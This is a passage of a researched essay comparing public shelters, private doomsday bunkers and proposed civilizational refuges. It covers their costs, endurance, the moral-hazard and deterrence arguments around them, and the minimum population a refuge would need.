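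Germany has public shelters for about 480,000 people, or 0.57% of the population, but stopped maintaining them in 2007. It is now looking for existing rooms that could be used as shelters instead. According to Table.Media's *Fachinformation Schutzraum*, the federal government will pay to equip these rooms until 2029, but not to store, maintain or replace the equipment. Switzerland's experience with 40-year-old filters suggests the lack of funding for upkeep and replacement will become a problem.

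Israel has required builders to put a reinforced room in new homes since the early 1990s, after Iraqi missiles hit its cities. The room is inside the home because people may have 90 seconds or less to reach it, the shortest warning that any of these countries plans for. These rooms have probably had more real use than any other shelters described here, but only for minutes or hours at a time.

### Why the American programme lapsed

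The United States tried a cheaper approach. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million for civil defence, a little over a dollar per American. Most of the money went on finding basements and corridors in existing buildings with enough concrete or earth around them to block fallout. Officials marked these with yellow and black signs and stocked many of them with water drums, medical kits and hard biscuits. The food ration for a two-week stay was about 10,000 calories per person, or roughly 700 a day.

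Existing buildings didn't have enough space in the right places, so Congress considered subsidising new shelters. The bill passed the House of Representatives in 1963 but stalled in the Senate the following year. Public interest had faded after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests, and protecting cities against blast would have cost many times more than protecting people from fallout. By the end of the decade the government had stopped restocking the shelters, and the biscuits stored in them went rancid.

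Switzerland's programme survived similar changes of mood partly because most of its cost was included in the price of new buildings, so it didn't need a vote every year. The Swiss parliament reconsidered the shelters in 2011 and voted to keep them.

### Do shelters make war more likely?

Many American critics thought a successful shelter programme would be worse than a failed one. They argued that deterrence works because neither side has a reason to strike first if each can destroy the other's population even after being attacked. Effective shelters would weaken the Soviet threat of retaliation, so Soviet leaders might suspect that the Americans were preparing to attack. They could respond by building more warheads, which was cheaper than building shelters, or, in a crisis, by firing before everyone was underground. American leaders might also take more risks if they thought most of their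 people would survive.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, made the best-known case for the other side in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He argued that deterrence could fail through accident or miscalculation, and that a war with 20 million dead would be a very different disaster from one with 100 million. In his view, a country that refused to prepare would be accepting tens of millions of avoidable deaths. He also argued that shelters would not make a first strike attractive, since the attacker would still lose its cities and industry.

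A little algebra shows where they disagree. Suppose that without shelters the probability of war is *p*, and that shelters would save a fraction *s* of the people it would otherwise kill but raise the probability to *p′*. They reduce the expected number of deaths only if

*p′*/*p* < 1/(1 − *s*)

Shelters that save half the people a war would otherwise kill are worthwhile unless they at least double the chance of war. If they save only a tenth, an increase of about 11% in that chance is enough to cancel the benefit. Nobody can measure *p′*, the chance of war with shelters, but the critics' case was strongest against a programme like the American one, which gave people in the cities that Soviet missiles would hit little protection from blast.

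The objection that shelters could be cover for a nuclear first strike is much weaker against Switzerland and Finland, because neither has nuclear weapons. The Swiss also shelter close to home, which makes their preparations less alarming than the mass evacuation of a capital, although other countries would still notice people across Switzerland clearing out their cellars.

### Could they keep the species going?

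National shelters have some strengths that the leaders' bunkers lacked. There are hundreds of thousands of them, so a single failure or bomb could disable only a tiny fraction. They would also take in whole families. If only one Swiss resident in a thousand survived, nearly 9,000 people would remain, far more than the hundred that Hanson assumes humanity needs.

But these strengths matter only if the shelters can outlast the catastrophe. In a severe pandemic, they would have the same problem of late entry as the leaders' bunkers, and anyone already infected would be sitting a metre from the next person. The gas filters could keep germs out only while everyone stayed inside, and the household supplies would run out in about a week.

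The shelters would work much better against fallout, since people could stay inside for the necessary two weeks if they had brought enough food and water. But like the officials in the bunkers, they might come out to find that the harvest had failed.

That last problem would be cheap to reduce. An adult needs roughly 220 kilograms of grain a year for basic calories, which would take up about 0.3 cubic metres, or an eighth of the space allotted to each person. A year's supply for 9.3 million people would be about two million tonnes. At around $250 a tonne, it would cost half a billion dollars, a small fraction of the cost of rebuilding the shelters. People can't live well on grain alone, and somebody would have to store it and replace it as it aged. But it could be kept outside the shelters, in ordinary warehouses, and would feed just as many people in a famine that followed a distant war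 or an asteroid impact.

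## What do private buyers of survival shelters get?

Companies sell shelters to people who want more protection than their government provides. The cheaper ones resemble Swiss basement shelters. Sellers say the most ambitious can support people underground for five years, far longer than the stays for which Cold War governments stocked their own bunkers.

Some builders put shelters under private houses and gardens. Paul Weldon, who runs the British firm The Panic Room Company, says he charges about £100,000 to secure an existing basement and at least £500,000 for a purpose-built bunker (Taylor, 2026, *How to survive the apocalypse, according to the world's best doomsday preppers*). He recommends 8 by 4 metres for a family of five, which is about six times the floor space per person of a Swiss shelter. He says most clients want short-term refuge from a flood, serious unrest or a "dirty bomb",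 which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. A well-built shelter may be worth having for those purposes.

Other developers lease out bunkers in shared communities or convert old missile silos into flats. A few firms, such as the Czech company Oppidum, build luxury complexes to order. Oppidum asks €7.5 million for its entry-level model and $40 million for its most expensive one, which has its own power supply and an art vault, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026).

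| | Price | Price per place | Length of stay | What outsiders have seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden bunker (Weldon) | from £500,000 | £100,000 | short | builder's own figures |
| Vivos xPoint | up to $55,000 empty, $130,000–140,000 fitted out | $13,000–14,000 | depends on the tenant's supplies | 575 shells, a few dozen permanent homes |
| Survival Condo | $1.5–4.5 million | about $270,000 (at cost) | five years | a finished building, but no long test |
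| The Aerie | $300 million for the whole project | $480,000 | – | no sign of a finished site |

The xPoint figure is based on ten people per bunker, the low end of the range Exame gives. The Survival Condo figure is the $20 million its owner says he spent, divided by its 75 places.

### The Survival Condo

In 2008 Larry Hall, a property developer and former government contractor, bought a silo in Kansas that the US government had built in the early 1960s for an Atlas nuclear missile. He turned it into a 15-storey underground block of flats with a swimming pool, a cinema and a shop. Half a floor costs about $1.5 million, and buyers must pay in cash because banks won't finance this kind of home, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Survival Condo Silo 1, Kansas*.

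The fullest outside account is by Bradley Garrett, who spent three years with nearly 100 "preppers" (people who prepare for disasters) in six countries and wrote the book *Bunker* about them. *Doomsday prepping in the age of coronavirus* (Garrett 2020) describes the tour Hall gave him in 2018. Garrett saw the blast doors, the air filters, the food store and a finished flat, but most of the numbers came from Hall. He also told an interviewer, in Times Higher Education's *Going underground*, that he tries to empathise with preppers and does not see it as his role to tell them they are wrong. His account is therefore stronger evidence of what Hall has built than of how long it would work.

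The claim of five years' food is believable. Five years of grain for 75 people would take up about 110 cubic metres, which would cover one floor to a depth of less than 70 centimetres. The silo can also store 75,000 gallons of water, as much as the Greenbrier had for 1,080 people.

Power is much more doubtful. Hall told Garrett that the silo was using 50 to 60 kilowatts, of which a wind turbine supplied 16 to 18. He didn't expect the turbine to survive five years of ice storms and hail, and he had ruled out solar panels as too fragile for tornado country. He said either of his two diesel generators could run the building for two and a half years. Running the silo at 50 kilowatts for five years would take about 2.2 million kilowatt-hours, or about 156,000 gallons of diesel at the rate assumed earlier for Cheyenne Mountain, which is nearly four times what the Greenbrier's tanks held.

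A reporter from the local public radio station, KCUR (2017), had visited the year before and described only half a year's fuel. Hall may have bought more between the two visits, or he may have been telling Garrett how long the engines would last. If half a year is right, the diesel would run out years before the food. Residents could make the diesel last longer by closing the pool and the cinema, although Hall considers such amenities essential to survival. Garrett notes that a complete loss of power would kill everyone inside.

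Hall also calls the silo "a completely closed system", but its air supply depends on filtering air from outside, so it lacks surface independence.

His sales figures are also unclear. When Michigan Public (2012) reported from the silo, the first flat was still unfinished and many more people had enquired than bought. Hall later said he had sold all 12 units, according to the Miami Herald's *Enjoy freshly-baked brownies in a luxury underground condo as doomsday rages outside*. Yet *Gym, pool, theater, dog park*, a feature on the project, quotes him in January 2020 as saying he had four left. Those may have been in a second silo he was converting nearby.

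Even if the silo worked as advertised, its 75 people would fall short of Hanson's minimum of a hundred. Hall designed the flats to double as second homes, so many owners would arrive only after a crisis had begun. The government bunkers had the same weakness in a pandemic.

### Vivos xPoint

Vivos xPoint, near Edgemont in South Dakota, is much cheaper and has had far more trouble. The US Army stored munitions in the site's 575 concrete bunkers from 1942 to 1967. The bunkers stand above ground, covered with earth and about 120 metres apart. Robert Vicino, a Californian businessman, began turning the site into a survival community in 2016.

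Tenants pay up to $55,000 in advance for a 99-year lease on an empty shell of about 200 square metres. They also pay $3,000 for water and about $2,500 a year in fees, according to Bart Pfankuch, who investigated the site for South Dakota News Watch in 2024. County records show that Vicino's company bought three parcels of land there for $2.5 million in 2020. If the parcels included all 575 bunkers, each cost the company about $4,300, less than a tenth of the highest lease price.

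Fitting out the shell costs more than the lease, and may take years. One tenant says in a lawsuit that she agreed in 2020 to pay Vivos about $94,000 for the work and that it was still unfinished four years later. A couple from North Dakota paid about $140,000 for the lease and the building work, and were still waiting after three years.

Vivos's advertising shows a clinic, a restaurant, a shop and a gym. Vivos had completed none of them by spring 2026, according to *A Luxury Survivalist Community Is Tearing Itself Apart*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times. Vicino's son Dante, who runs the site, says Vivos still plans to build them but has trouble finding workers. He also says tenants have leased about a third of the bunkers and people live full-time in a few dozen. Vivos claims the site could hold 5,000 people.

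Tenants paid for security, among other services, but when Pfankuch visited in October 2024 the gate was open and unguarded. Vicino said he had recently hired a private security firm. Two months before the visit, a resident had shot a Vivos subcontractor in the chest after a long dispute that began with a faulty septic system. The subcontractor survived, and the state supreme court later agreed that the resident had acted in self-defence.

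The site offers little protection against disease, since residents come and go. One couple leased a bunker in 2020 to be safe if disaster struck, but the husband died of COVID-19 shortly after they moved in.

Pfankuch counted at least 16 legal actions involving residents, neighbours and Vivos by the end of 2024. Vivos won an important one on 23 April 2026, when the state supreme court sided with it over a tenant it had tried to evict for brandishing a gun (Ellis 2026, *Court rules in favor of landlord in Army bunker dispute*). Vivos had banned brandishing guns only after he signed his lease. The judges found that the company had changed the rules reasonably and in good faith, though the tenant can still fight his eviction on other grounds, according to Pfankuch.

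A larger case could threaten the company itself. In September 2025 six tenants sued for the return of everything leaseholders had paid, and their lawyer told Pfankuch the total could exceed $17 million for as many as 150 people. A year later the judge had not decided whether the six could sue on behalf of the other leaseholders, according to El Español's *El mayor complejo de búnkeres privados antinucleares vive su apocalipsis* (2026). An investor who says he put in more than $1 million has since filed a federal civil suit alleging that money meant for construction went elsewhere, according to KOTA Radio's *Lawsuit Accuses Vivos xPoint Owner of Fraud, Racketeering Activities* (2026). Nobody has proved his allegations in court, and Vicino faces no criminal charges. Vivos denies fraud, and Vicino blames the complaints on a few "bad apples".

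### The Aerie

A Virginia company called SAFE (Strategically Armored & Fortified Environments) has announced the Aerie, an underground club for 625 members, with a budget of $300 million and suites of up to 1,858 square metres. Breezy Scroll, a news site drawing on a Forbes article, reported that the first site was due to open in Virginia in 2026, followed by others in 50 American cities. In September 2026 Exame still described the Aerie only as an announced project. There seems to be no independent report of construction or a finished site, so the features promised to buyers may still be only plans.

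### What would fail first

The operator could go out of business before any catastrophe happens. If, for illustration, a shelter company had a 3% chance of failing each year, it would have a 74% chance of lasting ten years, a 22% chance of lasting fifty and only a 5% chance of lasting the 99 years of an xPoint lease. The six tenants suing Vivos want to take over the bunkers and the land beneath them if the company cannot pay.

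A solvent operator still has to keep replacing equipment. Hall said his bank of 386 submarine batteries would last 15 or 16 years. If he installed them around 2012, they will need replacing in about 2027 or 2028. His air filters cost $30,000 each. In peacetime an operator can buy replacements as needed, but after a global catastrophe the residents could use only the spares they had already bought.

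Owners must also be able to reach their shelters. One xPoint leaseholder keeps a year's food in his bunker but lives in Las Vegas, more than 1,000 kilometres away. He told the Wall Street Journal that he could use the bunker in an emergency "if I can get there". Buyers who plan to fly to a refuge need a pilot, fuel and an open airport.

Guards' wages might be worthless after a collapse, so they would need another reason to stay. The obvious one is a place inside for their families, but six guards with families of four would take up 24 of the Survival Condo's 75 places. If the owners didn't promise this, they would be relying on armed people they planned to lock out.

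### What technology leaders have built

The best-documented example is the estate of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Exame puts the cost of the land and construction at $270 million and describes an underground space of about 420 square metres with a blast-resistant door. Zuckerberg has called the space a "little shelter" and denied that it is a doomsday bunker (Harrison Dupré 2025, *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*). Most of the money presumably went on the estate above it, so the space is much less remarkable than the price suggests.

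Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land on the Californian coast that he could fly to. He has more recently mentioned reinforced concrete basements. The investor Peter Thiel became a New Zealand citizen in 2011, but in 2022 local authorities refused permission for his partly buried lodge because it would have spoiled a protected landscape. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, once guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some kind of "apocalypse insurance", counting houses in remote countries as well as bunkers.

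The most quoted remark comes from *Empire of AI* by the journalist Karen Hao, who reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is generally more intelligent than people.) In Hao's account, he expected governments to want the technology so badly that its scientists would need protection. The remark is second-hand, and it does not show that OpenAI built a bunker.

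Foundations linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building bunkers there for a catastrophe that killed 50% to 99.99% of humanity, according to 2023 court filings cited in The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026). They never went ahead with the plan. The same article reports that some employees of the AI company Anthropic are looking for remote properties to use as private refuges. It doesn't describe any purchases, despite its headline about technology workers buying bunkers.

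Demand seems to have grown more widely. *Sales of nuclear bunkers are soaring right now* (Mendoza, 2024) reported rising sales even though experts considered the bunkers basically useless in a nuclear blast. They could still help people far enough away to face only fallout. Weldon says underground shelters now make up half of his business, a shift that began with the war in Ukraine. Exame cites surges in demand of up to 1,000% during conflicts, but this is weak evidence because the figure comes from manufacturers through a consultancy.

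### Do private refuges make powerful people careless?

Harrison Dupré argues that the billionaires driving the AI race have the property, bunkers and guns to survive the consequences of their own actions. The underlying worry is that people with insurance may take more risks because they would bear less of the loss, which economists call moral hazard.

Imagine a company leader who would gain *B* from a decision that adds a probability *q* of global catastrophe, and who would personally lose *L* if the catastrophe happened. If she thinks only of herself, she goes ahead whenever *q* is less than *B*/*L*. If she believes that a refuge would spare her a fraction *s* of the loss, she goes ahead whenever

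*q* < *B* / ((1 − *s*) × *L*)

If *s* is a tenth, she tolerates 11% more risk, and if it is nine-tenths, she tolerates ten times as much. Her decision depends on how well she thinks the refuge would work, so a useless bunker would still raise the danger for everyone if its owner trusted it.

But *s* is probably small for anyone who thinks it through. A survivor would still lose her company, most of her friends and the economy that gave her money its value. People who fear AI also have less reason to trust a bunker, because a hostile AI might search for them. Besides, this leader was already ignoring the losses of eight billion other people before she bought a refuge. Taking it away would make her somewhat more careful about her own life, but she would still ignore those much larger losses.

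People who take a danger seriously are more likely both to prepare for it and to argue for caution, so owning a refuge is not a sign of indifference. Altman, for example, publicly supported a call in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down. But having supplies did not keep him from spending the previous decade building more powerful AI. Exame adds that technology billionaires also prepare for war, climate disasters and a popular backlash against their wealth, and that Altman has cited armed conflict.

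There is some evidence that preparing for a disaster can take the place of trying to prevent it. *Climate futures*, an interview study of scientists, quotes a psychologist who bought a house where her family could grow food and planned to teach her daughters to defend themselves when society broke down. The researchers describe this outlook as focused on preparing for the worst outcomes instead of preventing them. However, the interview cannot show whether she would have done more about climate change without the house, and she has far less power over the climate than an AI company's leader has over AI.

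Garrett partly defends preppers. He found them "ultimately hopeful, if a little selfish", and some told him that their supplies had relieved pressure on shops and hospitals during the pandemic. That is a good reason to keep supplies at home, but a weaker reason to buy a $3 million flat in a silo.

Nobody seems to have run a proper test, which would compare the risks that leaders accepted before and after they acquired a refuge. The effect on public policy may be easier to predict, because people with private refuges have less to gain from public ones and some of them have great political influence. Switzerland largely avoids this problem because its law provides shelter for everyone, including the people who decide whether to keep paying for it.

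## What purpose-built refuges have been proposed, and what would they cost?

A few researchers have proposed refuges whose occupants would repopulate the Earth, an aim that the builders of the bunkers, shelters and silos described so far did not have. Their cost estimates range from under $10,000 a place to more than $100 million, largely because the researchers disagree about how long people would have to stay inside and what they would have to survive.

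### Jebari's underground refuge

Jebari describes a refuge for about 150 people aged 18 to 40. They would live underground, far from cities and military targets, in an old mine, a cave or a disused government shelter. The group would have roughly as many men as women, because a skewed ratio may increase competition for partners and cause friction. The refuge would need provisions for at least a few decades, so residents would grow some food using hydroponics and fish tanks. They would also have tools, manuals and solar panels for rebuilding. Diesel generators are impractical for such a long stay, so Jebari proposes a small nuclear reactor, such as a Toshiba design meant to run for 30 years without refuelling.

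Hardly anyone would agree to spend a whole life underground, so governments would draft residents at random for about a year, much as American courts call up jurors, and pay them a little for lost income. New residents would spend at least a few weeks in quarantine. A small staff of engineers, doctors, psychologists and horticulturalists would live alongside the residents.

The location would be a state secret, and residents could seal the doors from inside against anyone hostile or infected. But those with relatives outside might want to open the doors too early. Jebari suggests requiring a majority vote to open them, or a lock that closes for a while after a sign of catastrophe, such as a collapse in share prices. In the COVID-19 pandemic, markets did not crash until late February 2020, about eight weeks after China reported the first cases, so a lock triggered by share prices would have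 closed late.

Some of these features conflict. The refuge should be remote, but survivors would later need rich soil, surface water and a moderate climate, and Jebari admits that such places are rarely far from people. Rotation also makes secrecy harder, since after 30 years some 4,500 former residents would know about the refuge.

### The risk in rotating residents

Continuous occupation is meant to keep out a disease that spreads before anyone notices it. Rotating the occupants weakens that protection, because each new group could bring the disease in.

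Suppose that a pathogen spreads unnoticed for *s* months, that newcomers spend *q* months in a quarantine that fails to reveal it, and that all the residents change over on one day each year. The chance that the changeover lets the pathogen in is then at most

(*s* − *q*)/12

If a pathogen spreads silently for six months and quarantine lasts one month, infected newcomers could enter undetected for five months. A refuge that changes residents once a year would have a 5 in 12 chance, or 42%, of doing so in that period. If a few residents changed over every month instead, some newcomers would almost certainly enter during it. Each extra month of quarantine reduces the risk as much as detecting the pathogen a month earlier. Building several refuges also helps, because if four of them changed residents in January, April, July and October, at least two would stay closed throughout any five-month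 period.

Some islands already have similar protection. In *Biodefense Shelters*, the blogger Vaniver considers an island that a ship reaches about once a year. If a pandemic took six months to notice, the islanders would have about an even chance of hearing about it in time to turn the ship away. A refuge with yearly rotation and a month's quarantine would raise that chance only to 58%, so it would need a longer quarantine or much better testing to justify its cost. Vaniver concludes that most of the value comes from having the first refuge, and that a new one would only add to those that already exist.

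### What the submarine comparison leaves out

Jebari bases his cost estimate on the Ohio class, a nuclear-powered American missile submarine with a crew of 155. He gives its price as $2 billion and says a refuge would still be a bargain at ten times as much. He compares this with a Moon colony. A published estimate for a four-person base was $35 billion, plus $7.35 billion a year to run it. Scaling this up to 80 colonists gives $700 billion, plus about $150 billion a year.

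Almost any refuge on Earth looks cheap compared with that. The scaling is crude, because 80 colonists could share equipment that even a base for four would need. But Jebari thinks the original estimate was optimistic and the true cost might be two or three times higher. A refuge can be far cheaper than a Moon colony and still be a worse use of money than vaccines or food stores.

The submarine isn't a good guide to the cost of a refuge either. The US Navy ordered its Ohio-class boats decades ago, and their replacements cost several times as much. A submarine carries months' worth of food rather than decades' worth, and has no room for farms. Jebari also includes running costs for the Moon colony but not for the refuge. His factor of ten may cover all this, but he gives no breakdown, so readers can't check.

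According to Jebari, Hanson had suggested raising some of the money by selling tickets that would let people enter a refuge in a crisis, partly because the ticket price would show how likely buyers thought a catastrophe was. The drawback is that ticket-holders would arrive late.

### Surface independence

Baum and colleagues say any refuge should be isolated, secret, self-sufficient and continuously populated. It should hold enough people to repopulate the world, along with seeds, tools and books to help them. It should also be easy to reach and pleasant to live in, and its residents should be able to monitor the outside world so they know when to leave. No refuge could fully meet all these criteria, because a place that is easier to reach is harder to isolate and hide.

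Surface independence has been called the "gold standard" for refuges, because a refuge cut off from the surface is protected from both the catastrophe and hostile survivors. Such a refuge could be underground, underwater or in space.

Underground, residents would have to get rid of waste heat, for example by piping it into rock, groundwater or a glacier. They would also need food. Stockpiles take up room, while growing plants would freshen the air but might make the refuge less independent of the surface. Making food chemically would use less energy than growing plants, though people might not enjoy eating it. The main obstacle to building refuges in space is cost, and Baum and colleagues propose reducing it by adding refuges to missions planned for science, politics or commerce.

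### Submarines as refuges

Nuclear submarines can already operate independently of the surface for months. They make oxygen and fresh water from seawater, which also carries away the heat from their reactors. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green compare several ways to use submarines as refuges, from making small changes to existing boats to building giant new ones.

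The cheapest proposal is to leave military submarines on their normal duties but add women to the crews and stock the vessels with seeds, books and several tons of survival equipment. Turchin and Green estimate the extra cost at $1 million to $100 million. They guess that 35 to 70 nuclear submarines are at sea at any time, and say that making half the crews female could create 20 to 60 refuges.

A more ambitious option is to convert an old submarine by replacing its weapons with food and equipment, which would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Turchin and Green suggest painting it yellow and sailing it under the United Nations flag with a crew from rival powers. It would broadcast a signal to show that it was not a warship, and the crew could switch the signal off if they needed to hide. The most ambitious option is an "ark" that could support 2,000 to 5,000 people for decades.

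These estimates are preliminary and do not always agree. Turchin and Green price the ark at $20 billion in one place and up to $100 billion in another. They estimate that a specially designed submarine would cost $2 billion, but that a fleet of about ten would cost $100 billion. They say a converted submarine could operate independently for six months, but that an Ohio-class submarine could carry five years of supplies.

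A submarine could plausibly carry enough food for five years. Over that time, 155 people eating 220 kilograms of grain a year each would need about 170 tonnes, and the submarine can hold thousands of tonnes of supplies. Maintenance is the bigger problem, because submarines return to dock often and the docks might no longer work. One of the costlier options would give each submarine its own uninhabited island with a dock, stores and fertile land.

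### The turn to biological threats

From 2022, people planning refuges concentrated on engineered pandemics. That January, the biosecurity specialists Snyder-Beattie and Alley proposed bunkers where teams would cycle in and out after tests designed to catch even unknown pathogens, so that some part of humanity would always be in "preemptive quarantine". Snyder-Beattie put the cost at roughly $100 million to $300 million per bunker, but said he had lacked the time and logistics expertise to look into it properly. Neither said how many people each bunker would hold. If each held 150, the cost would be about $0.7 million to $2 million per person.

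Snyder-Beattie and Alley also suggested that occupants might develop medical countermeasures inside the bunker. A vaccine developed there could save people outside, which would make the bunker useful in a much wider range of pandemics. Even someone who cares only about people alive today would have a reason to pay for it.

In April of that year, Linch appealed in *Help us make civilizational refuges happen* for people to take on such a project. Linch and two colleagues listed three purposes for a refuge: developing countermeasures, helping civilisation rebuild, and preserving "cosmopolitan values" after a collapse. They gave the first and last the most weight. Potential funders were interested, but the group had no chief executive, and its ten-page technical plan was not detailed enough for a useful discussion with architects.

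Two months later, Horn (2022), in *Fønix*, announced a project, supported by EA Sweden, to create "the ultimate refuge". His team planned to compare 100 ideas before choosing one. In its early scoring, support for small island communities ranked first and an underground bunker scored noticeably lower. Horn then dropped this plan and continued the work of Linch's group.

A weekend meeting in Oxford that August produced a more pessimistic view. *Sheltering humanity against x-risk* (Korhonen 2022), a participant's report, concludes that shelters able to protect even a small group reliably from extinction are "probably infeasible" for technical, social and economic reasons. The ideas with the most support were to harden essential facilities, such as vaccine factories, and to help isolated communities resist disease, if they wanted that help. Korhonen saw some promise in test habitats for space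 travel, which could double as refuges.

Funding also became scarcer. The FTX Future Fund had listed shelters against biological weapons among the projects it wanted to support, but it closed after FTX collapsed that November.

### Plastic bubbles for mirror bacteria

Horn's later work deals with mirror bacteria, which quarantine alone could not keep out. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, but life uses mostly one form of each. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond poorly to mirror bacteria, and many natural predators of bacteria might be unable to eat them. If mirror bacteria spread through soil, water and air, outdoor air could become dangerous to breathe.

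*Last Line of Defense* (Horn, December 2024) proposed living in an inflatable plastic tent inside a garage, barn or warehouse. A fan would draw air through several filters in a row and keep the pressure inside the tent higher than outside, so air would flow out through any small hole. The surrounding building would stop gusts of wind from overcoming that pressure.

Horn wants the filters to achieve a 14-log reduction. One log means removing 90% of the bacteria, two logs 99%, and so on. He starts with the highest concentration recorded in dust storms, about ten million bacteria per cubic metre. At 40 cubic metres of air per person per day, four people would need 58,400 cubic metres a year, which he rounds up to 100,000. That air would contain a trillion bacteria. With filtration of *L* logs, the expected number getting through in a year is

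10^12 × 10^(−*L*)

Horn cautiously assumes that a single bacterium could kill everyone inside. He accepts a 1% chance of letting one in, so *L* has to be 14.

The evidence that filters can do this is incomplete. Tests at Los Alamos, an American nuclear laboratory, found that filters in series reduced plutonium dust by 12 logs on average and 10 at worst. On Horn's assumptions, a 10-log reduction would still let in about 100 bacteria a year. Adding filters should help, since five in a row would in theory give a 16.5-log reduction if each let through one particle in 2,000.

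A much lower target might also be enough. Snyder-Beattie told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that there was a "decent chance" that two logs would keep people alive, though nobody knows how common mirror bacteria would become. But a lower target would save little money, because the filters and ducts account for only $3,900 of Horn's $46,400 estimate for a fully equipped shelter.

The claim that protection could cost less than $10,000 per person is based on that $46,400, which covers materials for six people, including a year's food, and comes to $7,733 each. For four people, the same list would cost $11,000 each. Neither figure includes labour, a well or the surrounding building, and the power system is priced for a sunny place that needs no air conditioning. The first model for sale would cost about $39,000 for up to four people, without food or an independent power supply.

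Critics say the shelter could fail if air slipped past a worn filter gasket, or if a power failure let the pressure drop while there was a hole in the wall. Horn replies that the ducts would be inside the tent with the fan at their inner end, so a leaking duct would draw in clean air. This wouldn't stop air from bypassing the filter itself, so he relies on certified filter housings for that.

The critics also doubt that people could stay inside long enough. Mirror bacteria might ruin harvests for many years, so a year's food might fall far short. Without working factories, residents would need stocks of fans, batteries and gaskets, some of which deteriorate in storage. Horn accepts that the shelters would only give people time to find a lasting solution, and would count it a success if 70% of the shelters worked.

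Going outside would be especially dangerous. The best suit Horn found reduces exposure by a factor of 50,000, but he says an hour outside would require a factor of 10 million. His own 1% standard would require a factor of about a billion, since an hour's air would contain some 17 million bacteria. People could therefore go out safely only when concentrations were far lower.

### What exists so far

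No purpose-built, permanently occupied refuge appears to exist as of October 2026. Horn received grants from two philanthropic funds and started a company to sell his shelters, but it is unclear whether the company has sold any. He thinks most effort should go into preventing a mirror-bacteria catastrophe.

Snyder-Beattie now emphasises masks and ways to make ordinary buildings safer, such as filters and disinfectant vapours. He told 80,000 Hours that philanthropists could stockpile 30 million reusable masks for $300 million, which is also his upper estimate for the cost of a single bunker. The masks would protect far more people and help keep power and water running. A bunker would be better value only if a pathogen could get past the masks but not into the bunker.

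### How many people are enough?

A minimum viable population is the smallest group with an acceptable chance of surviving for many generations. A small group can die out through bad luck, such as a fire, an epidemic or a run of infertility. It also becomes inbred, so children are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene variant from both parents, which can cause disease or reduce fertility.

Jebari's minimum of 80 people for a refuge comes from a 2005 study by the geneticist Jody Hey, who estimated that roughly this many people founded the population of the Americas. Later genetic work suggests about 250. Neither figure is a minimum, because a successful migration doesn't show that a smaller group would have failed. It also doesn't show that 80 people are usually enough, since groups that died out left no descendants to study.

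Jebari bases the community size of 150 on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain, not on genetics. Hanson simply assumed a hundred.

Geneticists use the effective population size, *N*ₑ, which allows for the fact that not everyone contributes equally to the next generation. For *M* men and *F* women who are otherwise equally likely to have children, it is

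*N*ₑ = 4*MF*/(*M* + *F*)

The group loses about 1/(2*N*ₑ) of its genetic variation each generation, where *N*ₑ is its effective population size. With 75 men and 75 women, *N*ₑ is 150 and the loss is a third of a per cent. A submarine with 145 men and ten women has five more people aboard, but its *N*ₑ is only 37, so it loses variation four times as fast. In practice, *N*ₑ is usually even lower because some people have many children and others have none.

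Conservation biologists long recommended an effective population size of at least 50 to limit inbreeding in the short term and 500 to preserve the ability to adapt in the long term. In 2014, a group of geneticists argued that both numbers should double, to 100 and 1,000. By the newer standard, 150 well-chosen founders might be enough for the first few generations, but the population could not safely stay that small indefinitely.

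Fast growth after leaving the refuge would therefore matter a great deal. The group would lose less than 1% of its genetic variation if it doubled every generation, but about 3% if it stayed at 150 people for ten generations, and staying small would also leave it vulnerable to accidents and epidemics for much longer. Jebari proposes adding variation by storing frozen embryos, which would help if the freezers kept working and enough women were willing to carry the embryos.

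### What each place costs

Saving the species requires one group large enough to recover, so the total cost of a refuge matters more than the cost per person. Twenty-five of Horn's tents would house 150 people and cost about $1.2 million in materials, roughly a hundredth of the lowest estimate for one of Snyder-Beattie and Alley's bunkers. But the tents would have only a year's food, and people in different tents could not safely meet while the air outside was contaminated.

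The table shows each estimate per occupant. The costs of the three Cold War bunkers are in the prices of their time. The Snyder-Beattie and Alley figure assumes 150 occupants. Running costs are extra unless the table gives them.

| Refuge or shelter | Status | Cost per place | Promised endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss basement shelter | built | 1,400 francs more than an ordinary cellar | hours to days |
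| Greenbrier | closed | $13,000 | 40–60 days |
| Diefenbunker | closed | 37,000 Canadian dollars | 30 days |
| Cheyenne Mountain | in use | $285,000 | 30 days (weakly sourced) |
| Vivos xPoint | partly occupied | $13,000–14,000 | depends on the tenant's supplies |
| Survival Condo | built | about $270,000 | five years (owner's claim) |
| Mirror-bacteria shelter (Horn) | proposed | $7,733 in materials | one year of food |
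| Military submarines with added women and supplies (Turchin and Green) | proposed | $1,000–100,000 extra | four months |
| Pandemic bunker (Snyder-Beattie and Alley) | proposed | $0.7–2 million | not specified |
| Converted submarine, at $1 billion (Turchin and Green) | proposed | $3–10 million | six months |
| New submarine refuge (Turchin and Green) | proposed | $4–10 million | two years or more |
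| Underground refuge (Jebari) | proposed | $13–133 million | a few decades |
| Moon colony of 80 (Jebari's comparison) | hypothetical | $8.8 billion, plus $1.8 billion a year | indefinite, if self-sufficient |

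## Could a sealed refuge supply its own air, water, food and power for years?

Some proposed refuges would have to keep people alive for decades. The longest anyone has lived in a sealed habitat without regular deliveries is two years, and even then the managers had to add oxygen.

This example assumes a refuge that holds 150 people (Jebari's number), has 100 cubic metres of air per person, and stays shut for ten years. That is about 548,000 person-days, so every kilogram that one person needs per day adds up to about 548 tonnes.

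### Air

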